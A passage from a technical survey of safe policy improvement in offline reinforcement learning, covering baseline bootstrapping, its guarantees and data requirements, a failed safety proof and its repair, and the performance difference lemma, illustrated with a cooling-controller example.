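where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. A model of the environment counts as plausible if, for every pair, its next-state probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by no more than this margin in total. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true environment is one of the plausible models. The method then looks for the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the baseline:

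$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M\ \text{plausible}}\ \big[\rho(\pi,M)-\rho(\pi_b,M)\big]$$

The baseline's gain over itself is zero in every model, so the policy chosen for the best worst-case gain has a worst-case gain of at least zero. If the true environment is one of the plausible models, that policy performs at least as well as the baseline, with no error term in the guarantee.

The comparison uses the same model for both policies, so uncertainty that affects them equally cancels out. Suppose both policies pass through a state with an unknown reward of either +10 or −10, and the new policy earns 1 extra on the way there. The new policy scores 11 or −9 and the baseline 10 or −10, so the gain is 1 either way. A test that compares the new policy's worst case (−9) with the baseline's best case (+10) would reject this certain improvement.

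The best policy may also have to randomize. In another of their examples, two models are plausible. One action beats the baseline by 1 in the first model and matches it in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees any gain, but choosing between them by a coin toss guarantees an expected gain of 0.5.

The problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP. Even finding the worst model for one given policy is NP-hard. If only the new policy's return mattered, one could work backwards and choose the worst plausible transitions in each state separately. But here the worst model is the one that minimizes the new policy's return minus the baseline's. Where both policies take the same action in a state, transitions that lower one return may lower the other too, so one can't choose them separately for each state.

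The proof uses this conflict to encode satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Petrik and colleagues build a decision problem in which a model stands for a choice of values. One policy's return depends on whether every clause of the formula has a true part, and the other's depends on whether each variable keeps the same value wherever it appears. The gain reaches its lowest possible value only if some choice of values makes the formula true, so a fast way of finding worst models would also solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

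The problem becomes easy if the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly, because the baseline's return is then the same in all plausible models. Petrik and colleagues' practical algorithm assumes this. It did well in their tests on a model of website customers and on trading energy with a battery. However, Laroche and colleagues point out that if the baseline sometimes takes every action in every state, the assumption removes all the error margins, and the algorithm again relies on the maximum-likelihood model alone. The cooling controller is such a baseline, so after two lucky hot days with B, the algorithm would choose B on hot days.

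### Count, copy and reallocate

Laroche and colleagues' method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, limits which policies the algorithm may consider, instead of searching over all policies for the best worst case. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not the resampling method used for lower bounds. The method takes the log, the baseline policy and a threshold N∧ as inputs.

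1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the log. Pairs with fewer than N∧ examples form the bootstrapped set.
2. Build the maximum-likelihood model.
3. Starting with the baseline as the current policy, use the model to calculate the expected return of each action in each state, assuming that the current policy takes over afterwards.
4. In each state, copy the baseline's probability for every action in the bootstrapped set. Give all the remaining probability to the action with the highest expected return among the others.
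5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Steps 3 to 5 are policy iteration, a standard way of solving a decision process, with the copying rule added. Laroche and colleagues prove that this procedure ends at the best policy in the model among those that obey the rule. The rule adds hardly any computing time. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) describe the method as one of the most commonly used for safe policy improvement. Galesloot and colleagues combine it with a shield, a filter on risky actions.

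In the cooling example, the average log has 8 ordinary days with B and 2 hot days with B. With a threshold of 5, only hot-day B is in the bootstrapped set, so the new policy keeps using B on 10 percent of hot days and A on the other 90 percent. On ordinary days, the algorithm can choose freely between A and B.

- If B looks better on ordinary days, the policy scores 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.66 = 0.652.
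- If A looks better, it scores 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.66 = 0.612.

The baseline scores 0.616, so the second policy is 0.004 worse. The logs contain so few ordinary days with B that the algorithm wrongly prefers A in nearly 40 percent of them, which breaks the guarantee when δ = 0.05 and there is no slack. A slack of 0.004 allows for this loss, and the algorithm then meets the guarantee because it is very unlikely to make the larger mistake of using B throughout the heat. It makes that mistake only if the log contains at least five hot days with B and B then looks better than A. The chance of this is well under 1 percent, compared with at least 11 percent for plain learning, which could end up with a score of 0.54. Raising the threshold to 10 would usually put ordinary-day B in the bootstrapped set as well, and the algorithm would return the baseline unchanged.

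### The theorem and why copying works

Let π be the policy that the algorithm returns, M̂ the maximum-likelihood model and V_max the largest possible return in absolute value. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, π performs no worse than the baseline minus

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\big[\rho(\pi,\hat M)-\rho(\pi_b,\hat M)\big]$$

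The first term is an allowance for errors in the model, and the second is the improvement the model predicts. If the predicted improvement is larger than the allowance, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real gain. The corresponding bound for plain learning depends on the count of the rarest pair in the log, which is often zero. This bound instead depends on N∧, which the user picks, though a useful value of ζ requires a far higher threshold than the 5 to 20 typical of experiments.

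The cooling example shows why copying helps. Let a and b be the true success rates of A and B on hot days. The baseline and the new policy both succeed on a fraction 0.9a + 0.1b of those days, so b cancels when we subtract one rate from the other. It therefore doesn't matter that two days are far too few to estimate b.

In longer problems the cancellation is less direct, because the new policy may reach the states with rare actions more often than the baseline did. The proof handles this by treating the rare actions as part of the environment and considering only the moments when a policy takes a well-sampled action. Between two such moments, every policy that obeys the copying rule takes the rare actions with exactly the baseline's probabilities, so what happens in between follows the same probabilities for all of them. For every well-sampled state-action pair, the log also has at least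 N∧ examples of what followed, with the rare actions occurring at the baseline's rate.

In this rewritten problem, the estimated performance of any permitted policy, including the baseline, is within 2εV_max/(1 − γ) of its true performance, where ε is the square root in the formula. A comparison between a permitted policy and the baseline can therefore be wrong by twice that amount, which gives the factor 4.

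The argument requires that the baseline generated the log, since otherwise the rare actions would not appear at the baseline's rate. It also assumes that there are finitely many states and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Importance weighting needs neither of the last two assumptions, but it works much worse on long runs. The allowance in this theorem grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps ahead that matter, if V_max stays fixed.

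The N∧ examples also don't all have to come from the same state-action pair. For example, the probability of slipping on a slippery grid may be the same in every square. Engelen and colleagues pool the counts of pairs known to share their transition probabilities, which shrinks the bootstrapped set, and the proof still holds. In their tests, pooling combined with two ways of discarding actions that can't be optimal reduced the data needed by several orders of magnitude. The user has to know beforehand which pairs share probabilities.

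### Allowing rare actions to become rarer

Copying also preserves the baseline's mistakes. The cooling policy goes on using B on one hot day in ten even if B failed both times in the log. Laroche and colleagues therefore tried a variant in which the new policy may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. They compare the two rules in a state with four actions:

| Action | Estimated return | Baseline's probability | Rarely seen? | Copying rule | Lower-only rule |
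|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | no | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but on too little evidence, so neither rule raises it. The lower-only rule drops action 1, which looks worst.

On the cooling problem, the variant drops B on hot days unless both recorded days succeeded, so it drops B in about nine logs out of ten. The policy then beats the baseline, scoring 0.66, the best possible, or 0.62 if the algorithm picks A on ordinary days.

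The variant has no safety proof, because it acts on estimates that may be badly wrong. Suppose B really worked on 90 percent of hot days. It would still fail on at least one of two recorded days in 19 percent of logs, and the variant would then drop the better setting. The loss would be only 0.004, because the baseline rarely used B. Such small losses are fairly typical. The variant can move probability away from a rare action only in states that also have a well-sampled one, and in those states the baseline usually gave the rare action little weight. If every action in a state is rare, the variant copies the baseline, because the probabilities can't all go down and still add up to 1.

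Another reason to expect the variant to do well is that a reasonable baseline takes good actions more often than bad ones, so the actions it rarely takes tend to be bad. Laroche and colleagues note that repeated rounds of learning may be an exception, because a policy that has dropped an action collects no more data about it.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) presents a softer variant that limits the total change to the policy in each state according to the estimated errors. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that this variant's safety proof fails. Scholl and colleagues also tested a version that limits increases in the probability of uncertain actions but not decreases. It has no safety proof either, but it performed best of the whole family in 10,000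 runs on each of two benchmarks.

### Grids and random environments

Laroche and colleagues' main test uses the 25-square grid on which the baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. The agent starts in one corner and earns 1 for reaching the opposite one. It moves as intended 75 percent of the time, backwards 5 percent, and to each side 10 percent. For each log size, from 10 to 10,000 runs, they generated 100,000 logs, trained every method on each log and measured the true performance of the resulting policies. They report each method's mean performance over all its policies and over the worst 1,000 (1 percent).

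In the worst 1 percent, both versions of baseline bootstrapping stayed at or above the baseline, except that the copying rule fell slightly below it with a low threshold and only 10 runs of data. The lower-only rule did better than the copying rule. Higher thresholds made both more cautious, but with a threshold of 20 they still came close to the best policy on large logs.

The other methods each had some weakness:

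- Maximizing the worst-case return, without reference to a baseline, gave policies that stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal.
- Subtracting a penalty from the reward of rarely seen pairs worked very well on average, but only with a penalty coefficient of 0.003. At 0.004 the policies avoided the goal, and at 0.002 the penalty made almost no difference. Even at 0.003, some policies learned from small logs were catastrophic.
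- The safety test of Thomas and colleagues was nearly safe but improved less. Its best setting was δ = 0.9, a nominal confidence of 10 percent.

Laroche and colleagues chose these settings by looking at true performance, which an operator can't do. Baseline bootstrapping also requires choosing a threshold, but the results suggest that a poor choice matters less. If the threshold is too high, the resulting policy is close to the baseline.

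They then repeated the experiment with logs from a policy that moved at random, which breaks an assumption of the theorem. Both rules still clearly beat the other methods, but they were not completely safe with thresholds up to 10 and logs of up to 20 runs. The copying rule was now slightly better than the lower-only rule. This fits the explanation above, since a random policy's rare actions are no worse than its common ones.

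On the randomly generated environments, bootstrapping with a threshold of 10 was too cautious on small logs when the baseline was weak, but it caught up on larger ones. With a baseline nine tenths of the way from random to optimal performance, it was the only approach the paper calls safe, though the paper's use of "safe" allows some loss against the baseline. On a scale where the baseline is 0 and the optimal policy is 1, the paper describes −0.5 as still a good result. With so strong a baseline, −0.5 means losing 5 percent of the distance between random and optimal performance.

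### A helicopter and a neural network

Counts don't work when the state is a set of continuous measurements, because no exact state occurs twice. The helicopter task of Laroche and colleagues has four measurements, two for position and two for velocity, and nine possible combinations of thrust. A run ends with a reward of up to 10 if the helicopter leaves the area at a point close to a target corner, and with −1 if it flies too fast. Laroche and colleagues replace the count with the sum of the similarities between the present state and every recorded state with the same action. A recorded state contributes 1 minus its distance from the present state, or nothing if the distance is more than 1.

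They build this into DQN, a method that trains a neural network to predict the return Q(s,a) of each action. The training target for a recorded step with reward r and next state s′ is

$$y=r+\gamma\sum_{a'\ \text{rare}}\pi_b(a'|s')\,Q(s',a')+\gamma\Big(\sum_{a'\ \text{not rare}}\pi_b(a'|s')\Big)\max_{a'\ \text{not rare}}Q(s',a')$$

Ordinary DQN's target uses the highest Q(s′,a′) over all actions, so it can pick up overestimates of actions that rarely appear in the log. The baseline-copying target gives rare actions only the weight that the baseline gives them. In problems with finitely many states, it provably leads to the same policy as the counting algorithm, but there is no such proof for neural networks.

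With logs of 10,000 to 30,000 steps, ordinary DQN was much worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10 percent of runs had the lowest possible score. The bootstrapped version beat the baseline on average with any threshold of 1 or more, and in the worst 10 percent of runs with thresholds of 8 or more. It still improved on the baseline when the helicopter's motion had more random noise. The 300 runs for each log size came from only 20 logs, with 15 training runs on each, so two or three unlucky logs could account for all of the worst 10 percent.

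### Copying a baseline that nobody wrote down

If the baseline is a group of doctors, the learner has a record of what they did but no policy to copy. Simão and colleagues estimate the policy from that record, and their proof splits the new policy's gain over the true baseline into two parts. The first is its gain over the estimated baseline, which the usual guarantee covers because the estimated baseline could itself have produced the record. The second is the difference in performance between the estimated and true baselines, which they bound by the difference in how often the two visit each state-action pair.

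Raising the threshold reduces only the first part. Some extra slack is unavoidable, because without it one could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and be guaranteed to match that policy.

In the cooling example, suppose the controller happened to use B on 4 of 20 hot days. That count is still below the threshold of 5, so the algorithm copies B at 20 percent instead of 10. The policy then scores 0.644 or 0.604, and the lower score is 0.012 below the true baseline, three times the earlier shortfall.

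Simão and colleagues ran 250,000 tests on random environments with 50 states and a strong baseline. Copying the estimated baseline was slightly better on average than copying the true one, but with small logs its worst results were about as poor as those of the estimated baseline itself. On the harder helicopter task, where the true baseline scores 2.27, they trained on 1,000 logs of each size.

| Policy that the algorithm copies | 3,000 steps: runs above the baseline | 3,000 steps: average score | 10,000 steps: runs above the baseline | 10,000 steps: average score |
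|---|---|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| Estimate by a neural network | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| Estimate from similarity counts | 51.4% | 2.23 | 93.0% | 2.75 |
| None (ordinary deep learning) | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |

With 10,000 steps, the neural network's estimate is good enough for most purposes. With 3,000 steps, the algorithm returns a policy that is about as good as the true baseline on average but worse more than 40 percent of the time. Even when the algorithm copies the true baseline, its policy is worse than the baseline 7 percent of the time, which would violate a guarantee with δ = 0.05 and no slack.

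### Changing only well-sampled decisions

Letting the baseline act avoids the need to estimate it. If the baseline is a doctor, the new policy can recommend a treatment in some states and defer to the doctor in the rest. In *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024), the new policy recommends an action only if the action occurs at least N∧ times in that state and the average return after it is at least as high as the average return from that state under the baseline. States with at least one such action are called decision points. The algorithm plans over the decision points alone and treats everything the baseline does in between as part of the environment.

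The new policy can drop the rare actions altogether at a decision point. Unlike the lower-only rule, this method has a proof, and it never needs a separate estimate for a rare action. On hot days it compares the 18 days with A to all 20 hot days, which already include B at the rate the controller used it. If A does at least as well as the average, the policy always uses A; otherwise it defers to the baseline. In the cooling example this gives the same policies as the lower-only rule.

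The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{C(N_\wedge)}{\delta}}$$

where C(N∧) is the number of pairs that occur at least N∧ times. The proof adds up the advantages of the new policy's actions, meaning how much better each one is than following the old policy from the same state. The advantage is zero wherever the policy defers. Elsewhere its estimate is at least zero and rests on at least N∧ examples, so the true advantage can't be far below zero.

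This bound does not include the size of the state space. With 50 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05 and 20 well-sampled pairs, the allowance is about one-fifteenth of that in Laroche and colleagues' theorem for the same threshold, before subtracting the gain that their model predicts. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) has since tightened the bound for the copying algorithm. The method also handles an action that occurs often but leads to many different states, each of them rare. Methods that penalize uncertainty penalize such an action, even though an average over everything that followed it can be quite reliable.

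Sharma and colleagues tested this on a grid of 100 squares with a "careless expert" that acts optimally except in a few states, where it picks the worst action 90 percent of the time. Their method matched the others on average and was better in the worst runs. Baseline bootstrapping did noticeably worse when it had to estimate the expert's policy. The test suits their method, since nearly all the possible improvement lies in a few states.

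They also applied it to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Because the measurements are continuous, this version pools data from patients whose states lie within a chosen distance of each other. With a threshold of 50, the policy deferred to the doctors more than 95 percent of the time, leaving few enough recommendations for a doctor to review. It was the only method tested whose estimated performance was higher than the doctors'. That estimate comes from off-policy evaluation, not a trial. The guarantee for this version is also looser to allow for differences between the pooled patients, and it assumes a limit on how much their expected returns can differ.

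## How much data the proof needs

At the thresholds of 5 to 20 typical of experiments, the guarantee for the copying rule is empty. The grid of Laroche and colleagues has 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a largest return of 1. With δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the theorem is

$$\ln\frac{2\cdot 25\cdot 4\cdot 2^{25}}{0.05}\approx 8.3+17.3=25.6$$

and a threshold of 20 gives an error allowance of

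$$\frac{4}{1-0.95}\sqrt{\frac{2}{20}\cdot 25.6}\approx 80\times 1.6=128$$

Returns in the grid lie between 0 and 1, so no policy there can score more than 1 below another. The theorem subtracts the gain that the model predicts, but that gain can't exceed 1 either. (The logarithm belongs under the square root, as in the proof. Outside it, the allowance would be about 650.)

The calculation also works in the other direction. From a result of Petrik and colleagues, Laroche and colleagues derive how many examples of every pair would make plain learning from the maximum-likelihood model safe:

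$$N\ge\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

For a slack of 0.1, this comes to about 8.2 million examples of each pair. With 100 pairs, the log must contain at least 820 million steps, roughly 4,000 times as many as in the largest log in the grid experiment.

Copying the baseline removes the need to sample every pair, but the bootstrapping theorem has a constant of 32 where this formula has 8. If the model predicts no gain, a pair therefore needs 32.8 million examples before the new policy may depart from the baseline there. A predicted gain lowers that number. The best policy in the grid beats the baseline by 0.2, and if the model predicts all of that gain, 8.2 million examples per pair are enough to prove that the new policy is no worse, with no slack.

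Even in the small cooling example, where the discount factor plays no role, the theorem requires about 517,000 examples of a pair for a slack of 0.02. The old controller uses B on 8% of ordinary days, so collecting that many examples of B on ordinary days would take nearly 18,000 years. The t-test needed 6,900 days, and the copying rule already met the guarantee with a threshold of 5 and a slack of 0.004. The theorem is correct but far too pessimistic to explain why the method works.

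### Where the millions come from

The figure of 32.8 million is 32 × 100 × 400 × 25.6, rounded. The 100 is 1/0.1², where 0.1 is the slack. The slack is squared because halving the error of an average takes four times the data.

The factor of 400 comes from the horizon. An error in the estimated next-state probabilities affects every step that follows. With a discount factor of 0.95, about 20 steps matter, so the estimates have to be 20 times as precise, which takes 400 times the data. This assumes that the return is at most 1. If each step could earn a reward of 1, the largest return would be 20, and the count would rise by another factor of 400, to 13 billion.

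The logarithm is 25.6, and two thirds of it comes from a union bound over sets of next states. The proof has to limit the total error in a pair's next-state probabilities, and this total is twice the largest error for any set of next states. With 25 states there are 2²⁵ such sets, about 34 million, and the proof bounds the chance of a large error for each one and adds up these chances. The union bound only triples the count in the grid, but the term it adds to the logarithm grows in proportion to the number of states. With 1,000 states it makes up 693 of a logarithm of 705. A move in the grid can end in at most four squares, so most of the 2²⁵ sets don't matter. If every pair is well sampled, an operator who knows this can replace 2²⁵ by 2⁴ in the condition for plain learning, which cuts 8.2 million to 3.5 million.

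The remaining looseness comes from worst-case norms. The proof multiplies the total error in the probabilities by the largest possible return, as if all the misplaced probability had moved from the best state to the worst. In the grid, a wrong estimate confuses neighboring squares, whose values differ by only about a tenth. The proof also assumes that every pair has the largest permitted error and that all the errors push in the same direction. Laroche and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that one step of the argument is too large by a factor of 2. Removing that factor would cut the count fourfold.

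### Fewer successors per action

Wienhöft and colleagues reduce the union bound by changing the model within the proof only. If an action can lead to any of five states, for example, they replace this single random step with a chain of yes-or-no steps. The first determines whether the system goes to state 1. If it doesn't, the second determines whether it goes to state 2, and so on. Each step has two outcomes, so the 2^|S| in the logarithm becomes 2², or 4.

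The proof also has to cover the extra states the chain passes through, so the logarithm becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ), which grows only logarithmically with the number of states. The algorithm stays the same, and every policy performs as it did before the change.

They then tighten the bound further. With only two outcomes, the only unknown is a single probability, and the beta distribution gives a narrower interval for it than the general inequality does. Their derivation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of the probability as equally likely beforehand. The guarantee therefore depends partly on an assumption about which environments are likely, and not only on the randomness of the data.

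With the same settings as before, the formulas give these counts:

| Examples needed of each changed pair | 25 states | 100 states | 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original theorem | 32.8 million | 101 million | 903 million |
| Two successors per action | 18.3 million | 21.8 million | 27.7 million |
| Two successors, beta interval | 13.3 million | 16.7 million | 22.5 million |

The change hardly lowers the count for small problems and can raise it for very small ones. With four actions, the first version gives a lower count than the original only when there are at least seven states, so it would not help the cooling operator.

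Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that the required counts are still infeasible in practice. Their experiments start from an ordinary low threshold, compute the slack that the old theorem gives for it, and find the lower threshold that gives the same slack under the new bounds. In the 25-square grid, the beta version began to improve on the baseline with logs about half the size. But the matched thresholds all have the same slack, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. The experiments show that lower thresholds did well on these problems, but a user can lower the threshold without a theorem.

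### Knowing how the environment is built

Larger savings come from knowledge about the environment. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) studies factored problems, in which the state consists of several variables that each depend on only a few others. For example, a plant with ten components, each either working or broken, has 1,024 states and, with four actions, 4,096 state-action pairs. If each component's next condition depends only on the action and on two components, there are just 16 situations to learn about per component, and every recorded step supplies an example for all ten components.

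The errors for the ten components can add up, so each estimate has to be ten times as precise, which takes a hundred times as many examples. But the logarithm falls from about 722 to about 10. If the data cover all situations evenly, the factored version needs about 180 times fewer steps in total. Simão reports savings of "orders of magnitude" over algorithms that ignore such structure. The method can also improve the policy when the log covers only part of the problem, because what it learns in one state carries over to others.

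Engelen and colleagues use another kind of structure, shared parameters, to pool counts. In the grid, a move slips the same way in all nine inner squares, so the 36 pairs there can share one count. With 500 examples of each pair, the shared count is 18,000. The proof still holds because pooling merges identical random experiments into a longer one.

The two ways of discarding actions need no data. The first calculates each action's return twice, first assuming that chance always produces the worst possible outcome and then assuming that it always produces the best. If an action's best case is worse than another action's worst case, no optimal policy uses it, whatever the probabilities are. The second passes the formulas to an automatic solver, which can rule out more actions but takes longer.

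Even with pooling over 36 pairs and the beta interval, the proof still requires about 370,000 examples per pair in the grid, while the experiments used a threshold of 20. Neither change affects the factor 32 × 100 × 400 = 1.28 million in front of the logarithm.

### A safety proof that failed

The copying rule is all or nothing. A pair with 19 examples gets no change at a threshold of 20, and a pair with 20 gets full freedom. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* replaces this with a budget ε for each state:

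$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\le\varepsilon$$

Here e(s,a) is the uncertainty about the state-action pair (s,a), and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples of that pair. Moving probability to or from a rare action therefore uses more of the budget than moving the same amount between common actions.

The abstract calls the method "provably-safe", and the introduction adds that the guarantees hold under some assumptions. The paper has two theorems. The first applies only to policies that, in every state, do at least as well as the baseline according to the estimated returns of the actions. The algorithms don't enforce this condition, though they meet it if they stop after one round of improvement. The second theorem drops the condition and assumes instead that uncertainty grows only slowly from one step to the next:

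$$\mathbb{E}\big[e(s',a')\mid s,a\big]\le\kappa\, e(s,a)\quad\text{with }\kappa<\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The expectation is over the next state and the baseline's next action, and the inequality has to hold for every pair.

This condition is very demanding. No pair has a lower uncertainty than the one with the most examples in the log, so the average uncertainty of the pairs that follow it can't be lower either. With a discount factor of 0.95, κ must be below 1.053, so the pairs that follow must have at least about 90 percent as many examples, and few logs are this even. If the days in the cooling example were linked together with the same discount factor, the ratio for ordinary days with A would be 1.44.

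Scholl exposed the problem in a master's thesis, *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2021). *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample in which the only action in a single starting state leads to one of n final states with equal probability. After N visits to the starting state, each final state has about N/n visits, so its uncertainty is √n times that of the starting state. If the visits are uneven, the average uncertainty is higher. The assumption therefore fails whenever √n is greater than 1/γ. Two final states are enough for any discount factor above 0.707, and lower discount factors require more.

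Scholl and colleagues also tested the assumption on the randomly generated environments from the original paper's experiments, because its failure in an environment built to break it doesn't show that it fails in ordinary use. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and log for which the assumption held for all pairs. The original experiments used 0.95.

Scholl and colleagues base their repair on the first theorem. They add the missing condition to the algorithm as a constraint and correct how the theorem estimates returns. The original applies Hoeffding's inequality to returns calculated from the estimated model, but that inequality covers averages of independent values. Scholl and colleagues instead average the returns recorded after each pair, which they assume are independent.

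In each state, the new policy's advantage over the baseline is its estimated advantage plus an estimation error. The new constraint keeps the estimated advantage at zero or above, and the budget keeps the error within εG_max, where G_max is the largest possible return in absolute value. Adding up over all future steps gives a shortfall relative to the baseline of at most εG_max/(1 − γ), with probability at least 1 − δ.

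In the 2022 experiments, the repaired algorithm, with its added constraint, did slightly worse than the original soft variant and better than the copying rule. The soft variant worked well in these experiments but had no proof of its safety bound, although Simão and colleagues had already cited that bound as established.

### Two checks on a claim of proven safety

A reader could have caught the problem with two cheap checks. One is to put numbers into the bound. The uncertainty argument above shows that κ is at least 1, and with κ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the last term of the soft variant's second theorem is

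$$\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\kappa\gamma)}\,\varepsilon V_{\max}=15{,}600\,\varepsilon V_{\max}$$

Scholl and colleagues found that the best settings for the soft variant were ε equal to 1 or 2, with δ = 1. Setting δ to 1 allows the guarantee to fail every time, so the theorem would not have supported the results even if the assumption had been true.

A user can also test the assumption on the log, using the counts, the baseline's action probabilities and the estimated transitions to estimate both sides of the inequality for each pair. If the assumption has to hold for every pair, the best one to check first is the pair for which it is hardest to satisfy.

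Papers that correct others also need checking. Scholl and colleagues calculate that the copying rule needs 1,832,114 examples per pair in a river problem with 25 states and 5 actions, for a slack of 8 and δ = 0.05. But the formula gives that number for δ = 0.95, and about 2.07 million for δ = 0.05, which is just as impractical. Wienhöft and colleagues describe their first bound as ten times better than the original at around 100 states, but their formulas give a factor of 4.8 there and reach 10 at about 250 states.

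### Penalizing uncertainty or restricting the policy

Scholl and colleagues sort the methods into two groups by how they use uncertainty. The first group penalizes it by lowering the estimated value of actions with little data. For example, Petrik and colleagues introduced a reward penalty proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times a state-action pair appears in the data. Another method in this group assigns the worst possible return to any pair whose N is below a threshold. The second group, which includes the copying rule and its soft variants, restricts the policy.

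They compared the two groups on the randomly generated environments, with a strong baseline, and on the river problem. In the river problem, a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, but starts again upstream if it goes over. Methods that penalize uncertainty usually had the best average performance, especially with large logs, while methods that restrict the policy usually did better in the worst 1 percent of runs, especially with small logs.

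This makes sense because a penalty ranks actions without reference to the baseline. If every action in a state has little data, the algorithm still has to choose one, and the penalty doesn't favour what the old policy did. The right reward penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards. The best coefficient was 0.05 on the random environments and 2 on the river, while the best threshold for the copying rule was 10 on one benchmark and 7 on the other.

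Those settings came from a search for the best performance that ignored the guarantees. Scholl and colleagues then repeated the river experiment with settings that give a meaningful bound. They left out the copying rule because its policy would equal the baseline unless the log had far more than 10 million steps. With a budget of ε = 0.01, the repaired soft variant had a guaranteed minimum score of 21.5, which is 8 below the baseline's 29.5. Even this bound is weak, because a policy that paddles at random scores 20.7.

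The budget lets the policy change gradually as data accumulate. For instance, with 10,000 examples of each action in a state and δ = 0.01, the algorithm can move about 11 percent of the probability from one action to another.

The table gives the average performance in the worst 1 percent of runs. The best possible policy scores 43.1.

| Steps in the log | Repaired soft variant | The same, with a variance-based error bound | Penalty on estimated variance | Lower bound computed for the variance penalty |
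|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The third column uses a variance-based error bound, the same kind as the truncated inequality for importance-weighted returns. It needs fewer examples when returns vary little, and with a million steps it more than doubles the gain over the baseline. A stricter guarantee lowers performance. Halving ε raises the guaranteed minimum to 25.5, but with a million steps the score falls from 35.4 to 33.2.

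The variance penalty estimates how uncertain each action's return is and subtracts a multiple of its standard deviation. With 500,000 steps, an average of about 4,000 per pair, its lower bound is well above the baseline's score, so the bound indicates an improvement and not just a limited loss. But the penalty assumes a normal distribution and unrelated errors for different pairs, and it uses a first-order approximation of the variance, so like the t-test it is only approximately safe. All the bounds held in every run of these experiments.

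## Improving the policy in small steps

The methods described so far learn from one log and replace the policy once. Their guarantees need so much data partly because the new policy may lead into states that the old one seldom visited. An operator can instead change the policy slightly, run the new version, record fresh data and repeat. After a small enough change, the policy still visits nearly the same states, so data from the previous version remain a good guide to how the new one will perform. The theorems in this family quantify how small the change must be.

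### Why a good average can mislead

Suppose the cooling operator's choice today affects tomorrow. Setting A succeeds on half of all days. Setting B succeeds on 60 percent of days when the cooling coil is clear, but it leaves the coil iced the next morning. B always fails on an iced coil. An iced coil is clear a day later under either setting. The old controller always uses A, so it encounters ice only in the one run in twenty that starts with an iced coil. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is 5.

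Consider a candidate that uses B every day. Compared with following the old policy from the same state, B has an advantage of 0.1 on a clear coil and −0.5 on an iced one. After discounting, iced coils make up only 0.5 percent of the old policy's days, so B's average advantage over those days is 0.097. Multiplying by the effective horizon of about ten days gives a predicted gain of 0.97. But under the candidate, the coil is iced every other day, and the return drops to 3.14.

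The right average comes from the performance difference lemma of Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Write V(s) for the old policy's expected return from state s, and take any run of a new policy π′ with rewards r₀, r₁, and so on. Then

$$\sum_t\gamma^t r_t = V(s_0)+\sum_t\gamma^t\big[r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big]$$

because every V on the right appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. On average, the bracket is the advantage A_π(s_t, a_t) of the action that π′ took. Averaging over the runs of π′ therefore gives

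$$\rho(\pi')-\rho(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tA_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big]$$

where d_π′ is the share of discounted time that the new policy spends in each state. In the example, that share is 47.6 percent for iced coils. The average advantage is then 0.524 × 0.1 − 0.476 × 0.5 = −0.186, and ten times this is the loss of 1.86. A log of the old policy gives the average over the wrong states.

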